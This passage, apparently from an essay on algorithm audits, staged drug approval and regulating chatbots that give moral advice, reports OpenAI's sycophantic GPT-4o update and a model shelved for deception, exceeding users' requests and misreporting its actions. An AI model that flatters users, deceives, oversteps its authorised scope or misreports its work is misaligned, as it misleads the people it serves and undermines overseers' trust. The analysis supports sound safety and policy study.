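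Finally, an audit needs someone to state what the system is for. Obermeyer and colleagues could call the American score biased because its stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs. The programme was also meant to save money, and they accept that predicting cost was reasonable for that purpose. If saving money had been the only goal, the same data would have shown that the tool worked about equally well for both groups.

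### When a disparity is unfair

Even a complete audit can't establish that a difference between groups is unjust. Suppose 30 of 100 patients in one group and 10 of 100 in another need extra care, and a hospital has 20 places. If it gives every patient in need the same chance, an average of 15 places will go to the first group and five to the second. If it gives each group ten places, everyone in need in the second group gets help, but only a third of those in the first group do. The first rule equalizes patients' chances and the second equalizes the number of places per group. When groups differ in need and there are too few places, no allocation can do both.

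The liver score involves a similar choice, between urgency and years of life gained. Ranking by urgency favours older patients if they really would die sooner without a transplant, while ranking by years gained favours many younger ones. Some people would favour the young even if the gain in years were the same, because they have had less of a life so far. The specialist the *Financial Times* interviewed said patients found the bias especially unfair because younger people were often born with liver disease, whereas older people more often developed it through drinking and other habits. Many doctors would object to ranking patients by whether they were to blame for their disease.

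The audit does support a narrower criticism, that the score doesn't do what its designers said it would. NHS Blood and Transplant introduced it to allocate livers by years of life gained, but the five-year limit prevents it from counting most of the years a young patient would gain. People can agree on this even if they disagree about whether age should matter. They could respond by changing the calculation or by openly adopting urgency as the goal.

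Any correction involves another moral choice. Narayanan and colleagues suggest collecting longer-term data, or setting a target for the ages of recipients, which would require someone to decide the right mix. They are less keen on removing age from the calculation, because that would leave the five-year target in place. The patient organisations want the score to include quality of life on the waiting list, where some patients had become too ill to work or had thought about suicide. That could help people whose suffering the score does not currently count. But if the calculation also gave less weight to years lived with a disability after the transplant, as some health measures do, it would put disabled patients further down the list.

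## Staged release and approval

The British liver score and the American care score had both been ranking patients for years before researchers audited them. *Staged release* means widening access to a system in steps and requiring evidence at each one, so that a fault reaches fewer people before someone finds it. Drug regulators work this way up to approval, and they keep some control afterwards by attaching conditions to the approval.

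### Approval with conditions

The FDA can let a drug for a serious illness onto the market early through accelerated approval. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* describes how it works. To get this approval, the company has to show a change in a *surrogate measure*, such as the share of patients whose tumours shrink, that the agency considers "reasonably likely to predict a clinical benefit". The company must then run another trial to confirm that patients live longer or feel better. If that trial fails, the agency can withdraw the approval.

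Regulators attach conditions to ordinary approvals too. FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* distinguishes follow-up studies that a company must run by law from those it only promises in writing. In the European Union, an inverted black triangle on the leaflet tells patients and doctors that regulators are monitoring a medicine especially closely. Regulators can also restrict access to a dangerous drug. FDA approved thalidomide in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, but only registered doctors and pharmacies could supply it, and women who could become pregnant had to take regular pregnancy tests.

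### Late studies and slow withdrawals

Most early approvals of cancer drugs are later confirmed, at least by the regulator's own standard. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* followed 166 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, 61% had full approval, 18% had lost their approval and 20% were still pending. Withdrawal took a median of 3.8 years, and during that time patients were taking drugs for uses that later lost approval.

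Companies often finish the confirmatory trials late. Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome (2023), in *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval*, examined 177 trials that the FDA required for approvals between January 2012 and July 2021. The agency allowed a median of 3.5 years per trial. Of the 100 trials that were complete or due by September 2021, 54 were late, and 24 of those were still unfinished, typically almost two years past the deadline. Deshmukh and colleagues note that manufacturers face few consequences for delay. A law passed in December 2022 gave the FDA more power to insist that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug, and requires companies to report progress every six months.

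The problem persisted in 2025. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that 18 of 67 American cancer drugs awaiting confirmation had missed their deadlines. It also found that 23 approvals based on trials without a comparison group had lasted five years on average before being withdrawn, and one had lasted ten.

Regulators can be slow as well. As of May 2022, 25 drugs in Canada had gone at least four years without meeting the conditions of their approval, according to *Lessons from Canada's notice of compliance with conditions policy*. For about a quarter of the drugs with open conditions, a public register listed the trials as complete, so the companies may not have submitted the results, or the regulator may not have reviewed them.

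The FDA gives a more favourable account. It found that most follow-up studies were progressing on schedule in fiscal year 2024, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. The two accounts can both be true because they cover different studies. The FDA's figure includes all kinds of follow-up study, even those with deadlines years away, which are on schedule almost by default. Deshmukh and colleagues counted only confirmatory trials that were complete or past their deadline.

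A developer that promised to study its chatbot's effects after release would have the same incentive to delay, since the product would already be earning money. The condition would work better if missing the deadline carried an automatic penalty, such as having to go back to the previous version for personal advice.

### How a flattering update passed every stage

OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o within days of release, even though the update had gone through several stages of review. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. Automated tests measured skills such as maths and coding, along with chat performance and personality. Experts talked to the model in what the company called a "vibe check". Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly concerned malicious users and questions about subjects such as suicide and health. Finally,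 a small share of users received the new version in an A/B test, a live comparison with the old one.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, add detail from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had built many candidate versions, and the one known internally as HH did best in the A/B test. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH did too much to prolong conversations and praise the user.

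The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style, although some felt the model was slightly off. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. In both accounts, the company gave good metrics more weight than experts' unease.

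The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. Users soon complained that the model flattered them absurdly. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an older version, which took about a day.

A bigger A/B test would not have helped, because the test measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so a test on even 1% of them would have included five million people, over a thousand times as many as a large phase 3 trial. Cheng and colleagues later found that flattery makes people more willing to return to an AI and less willing to repair a quarrel. A larger test would have measured more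 precisely how much users liked flattery, but not how it affected their quarrels.

Using user approval to judge a chatbot's moral advice is a worse version of the problem with surrogate measures in medicine. Tumour shrinkage may predict survival poorly, but doctors at least have reason to expect that patients whose tumours shrink will live longer. User approval may go up as the advice gets worse.

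OpenAI could have run a suitable test at little expense by giving both versions a few hundred forum posts of the kind Cheng and colleagues later used and counting how often each version took the writer's side. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

The withdrawal also fixed less than it seemed to. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known as GG, because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Users spotted the problem with the withdrawn version, HH, within hours because its praise was ridiculous, but a version that sided with them slightly too often in family quarrels could have stayed in use for months.

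OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgment and the A/B results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, run a trial phase for volunteers and announce even subtle updates. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was overruling the testers on the basis of automated tests and A/B results.

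Testers' hunches can be wrong too, and a company that gave every tester a veto might never release anything. Treating an objection as a reason for a new test would be more practical. If a tester says a version flatters people, someone should measure the flattery before the release.

The commercial pressure also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 OpenAI set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. A live comparison that scores versions by how many users return each day would still favour a flattering one.

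### A model that failed before release

OpenAI made the opposite decision about GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. It had called the model state of the art in areas such as software engineering and science, and had planned to release it in October. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and gone beyond what users asked without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting what it had done.

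In both cases the model looked good on general ability. The difference is that in 2026 the company had tests for the behaviour that worried it, compared the new model with the old one, and stopped the release because of the results. Internal tests can therefore be enough when a developer already knows what to look for.

The case is weaker evidence about moral advice. Deception and overstepping are easier to define than unfairness to an absent brother, and nobody can know how much harm GPT-6.1 Astra would have done. OpenAI also made both decisions itself, and no outside body could have forced it to hold back the flattering update or stopped it from releasing GPT-6.1 Astra.

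### A possible sequence for a moral adviser

The table adapts the stages of drug testing to a new version of a chatbot that gives moral advice. The numbers are illustrative. The panel would be independent of the developer, like the committees that monitor a drug trial's results as they come in and can recommend stopping the trial.

| Stage | Who is exposed | What to measure | When to stop | Who decides |
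|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Nobody | How often the version condemns an absent person, or advises a break, without asking for basic facts; whether its verdicts change with the wording | It does worse than the current version, or a tester's objection remains untested | Developer, after an outside evaluator sees the results |
| Volunteers | 1,000 adults for a month | Regret and serious harm, from interviews and from transcripts that users share | The panel judges that the advice probably caused a serious harm | Panel |
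| Randomised comparison | A few per cent of users, half of them on the current version | Contact, apologies and regret after one, six and twelve months; the other person's view where the user permits | At least 13 of the first 20 serious reports concern the new version, or its users regret clearly more broken relationships | Panel |
| Conditional release | Everyone, in steps, once the one-month results are in | Reports, random samples of conversations and the later follow-up | A new pattern of serious harm appears, or the follow-up is late | Developer or panel; either can stop it |
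| Full release | Everyone | Reports and yearly samples | The evidence turns against the version | Developer or panel |

The volunteer stage could reveal only fairly common harms. By the rule of three, if none of the 1,000 volunteers was seriously harmed, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. The stage would mainly be useful for finding out what people do with the advice, and whether the interview questions make sense, before many more people are involved.

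A reasonable rule is to stop the comparison if at least 13 of the first 20 serious reports concern the new version. If equal numbers of people use the two versions and the versions are equally safe, each report is equally likely to concern either one, and the chance of reaching this threshold is about 13%. If the new version doubles the risk, the chance is 66%. Raising the threshold to 15 reports would cut false alarms to 2%, but would detect a doubled risk only 30% of the time. The lower threshold seems better because OpenAI needed only about a day to restore an older version of GPT-4o, so a false alarm would do little harm. The rule assumes that users don't know which version they have, because those who knew might report more readily.

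The comparison would have to be large. In the earlier example of two versions that differ in how often they advise cutting contact, each group needed about 58,000 people. Few drug companies could recruit that many, but a big chatbot company could. In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, about 0.7% of the sampled users were asking about relationships. At that rate, OpenAI could have found the 116,000 people needed for both groups among about 17 million users, 3% of its weekly audience in April 2025. In practice it would need more users, because many people wouldn't answer questions months later.

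Waiting a year for every result would be impractical, so the sequence allows conditional release based on the one-month results, much as accelerated approval does for drugs. The one-month results would be useful only if they predicted the later ones, so the first few comparisons should run for the full year to test whether a version that asks more questions leads to fewer regretted breaks.

A system that makes decisions needs a different early stage. A hospital can run a new transplant score in the background while still allocating organs by the old rule, then compare how the two rank equally ill patients of different ages. This comparison could have revealed the gap between younger and older patients' liver scores before any patient lost a place because of it.

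### Should the state decide?

A developer could adopt such a sequence voluntarily but drop it when a competitor released something better. Some researchers therefore want governments to license AI as they license drugs.

*Safe before sale* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, draws on interviews with 20 experts and a literature review. It concluded that foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots, are at least as complex as the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices and more novel. The institute recommends requiring approval before such a model goes on the market, with the burden of proof on the developer and audits by third parties. For high-risk uses, regulators should also require separate approval for the product built on the model. After release, an ombudsman could take complaints, and companies would have to restrict or retire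 a model that proved harmful.

The institute also lists weaknesses in its own proposal. High compliance costs could favour large companies, the regulator might depend too much on the industry's expertise, and the FDA mostly judges products with a narrow purpose.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) are more doubtful in *An FDA for AI*. They define approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a veto, so the regulator decides from the test results whether the company can go ahead. This gives companies a reason to test more than they otherwise would and to stay on good terms with an agency that will also judge their next product. But approval regulation depends on conditions that took medicine most of a century to establish. The regulator has to know what counts as one product, who makes it, which harms to measure and whether the company has really run the tests.

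For drugs, these conditions mostly hold. A molecule stays the same from one trial to the next, and researchers have long known how to look for liver damage. AI companies and their customers, however, can modify a model after the regulator has seen it, and some of the dangers of the most capable models are hard to list, let alone assign probabilities to. Even drug companies don't always meet their follow-up commitments. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments five years later.

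They are writing mainly about catastrophic risks, and the argument applies differently to moral advice. Bad advice about relatives is common enough that its frequency can be measured, so the lack of a known probability is less of an obstacle here. Disagreement about what counts as harm is a bigger one.

Carpenter and Ezell don't think the obstacles are permanent. American drug law began in 1906 with the power to remove products from sale, added review before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness only in 1962. AI regulation could similarly start with registration and reporting, and add a veto if the tests become good enough. *Certified Safe* (2024) more strongly supports approval regulation for the most capable models, but also recommends preparatory steps before governments apply it. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that, with a gradual approach, the worst harm might happen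 while regulators are still learning.

The AI Now Institute (2024), an American research group, argues that FDA-style regulation suits a particular application much better than a base model, because regulators can check whether a product is safe and effective for a stated use but can't foresee every harm from a general model. A transplant score would be a good place to start, since it has one purpose and hospitals record the outcomes. A general chatbot is harder to regulate this way, because the same model answers questions about family and about tax returns. A regulator could still license the chatbot's handling of personal advice, using a grader to identify the relevant conversations.

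American states are moving towards audits more than licences. In July 2026 Illinois enacted the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. OpenAI has backed two California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. A yearly audit is weaker than a licence, because the company doesn't have to wait for the auditor before releasing a model. An audit that covered only catastrophic risks could also miss harm from a chatbot's moral advice, such as the breakup of families.

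### Approving changes in advance

If a chatbot changed every week and each update took six months to review, the regulator would always be studying a version nobody used any more.

The FDA already addresses this problem in medical devices that contain AI through the *predetermined change control plan*, which Congress explicitly authorized in the same December 2022 law that tightened accelerated approval. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, what results would be good enough, and what could go wrong. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, but a change outside the plan generally needs a new review if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The Ada Lovelace Institute similarly recommends that companies document and share planned and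 foreseeable modifications to foundation models.

A plan for a moral adviser might let the developer correct facts, improve speed or fix software faults, provided the new version passed the agreed tests. Training on a new kind of user feedback or adding memory would require another randomised comparison, because either could change how the model treats the people users complain about.

Such a plan should require tests of the finished version as well as its parts. The GPT-4o update, for example, combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes may have caused the sycophancy in combination.

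Every version should also be compared with the one the regulator originally approved. Suppose a rule allowed each weekly update to give bad advice up to 2% more often than the last, a difference too small to notice. After a year of updates at that limit, the system would give bad advice about 2.8 times as often (1.02 to the power of 52), though no single update had broken the rule.

These plans suit a device with a narrow purpose better than they suit a chatbot. A manufacturer can say in advance how accurately a program must find tumours in a scan, but a developer and a regulator would have to agree which moral advice counts as bad before they could set a similar standard for a chatbot.

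### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI could withdraw its update because ChatGPT ran on computers under its control. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download and can't take the copies back. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, point out that a cloud company running such a model still processes its usage data. When people run it on their own hardware, there are too many small operators for anyone to collect data at scale. Monitors would then lose the denominator (the total amount of use) as well as the power to withdraw the product.

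A developer could reduce the risk by offering the model as an online service first, and publishing the parameters only after the randomised comparison. That would protect people from faults in the original version, but not from modifications others made later. Regulators could also focus on businesses that offer advice to the public, whichever model they use, and leave private experiments alone. A determined user could still avoid these controls, but most people use chatbots run by a company.

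### The cost of waiting

Delay can harm people too. Experts told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI's GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and better at recognising mental health problems. Another six months of checks would have left users with the worse model for longer.

How long to wait depends partly on how likely the new version is to be worse. Suppose a chatbot handles a million conversations about family quarrels a week and gives bad advice in 2 of every 1,000. If a new version would halve that rate, a 26-week delay results in 26,000 bad answers that immediate release would have prevented. If the new version would double the rate, and nobody would notice for 26 weeks without the checks, the delay prevents 52,000. Assuming these are the only two possibilities and the checks are always right, waiting reduces the expected number of bad answers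 only if the chance of a worse version is above one in three.

Most updates are probably less risky than that, which is a good argument against long delays for all of them but a weaker one against short checks. In the same example, a week's delay to test for sycophancy would lead to 1,000 bad answers. The delay would be worthwhile if the chance of a worse version were above about 2% and the tests caught the fault. Conditional release also reduces the harm from delay, because users get the new version while the longer follow-up continues.

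### A government office for moral advice

A licensing body that judged moral advice could easily become a censor. An official who thought children should never abandon their parents might refuse to license a chatbot that helped people leave cruel parents, and the next government might appoint someone with the opposite view. If every company had to satisfy the same office, chatbots could also become more alike in their morals, increasing the risk that a whole population's views would narrow.

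One way to limit this power is to let the regulator judge how a system reaches a verdict but not the verdict itself. The regulator could check whether a chatbot asks about violence before it recommends reconciliation, whether it gives the same answer about a brother as about a sister, and whether the developer has finished the studies it promised. A religious adviser and a secular one could both get a licence even if they disagree about divorce.

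But even procedural rules favour some moral views. Requiring a chatbot to ask for the brother's side treats fairness to him as more important than immediate loyalty to the user, and someone escaping years of abuse might find the question insulting. Choosing which outcomes to measure raises the same difficulty. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests involving the people affected, for example through panels or juries drawn from the public. Such a panel could help choose the outcomes and thresholds, but it would have to publish its reasons and disagreements, and many people would still think some of its decisions were wrong.

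The objection is much weaker for deciding systems. A public transplant service has to choose between urgency and years of life gained, and if no public body approves the rule, the people who write the algorithm make that choice instead. People seeking personal advice can still ask a friend, a priest or another chatbot, so the state has less reason to make such choices for them and more reason to ensure that developers measure the effects of their systems' advice.
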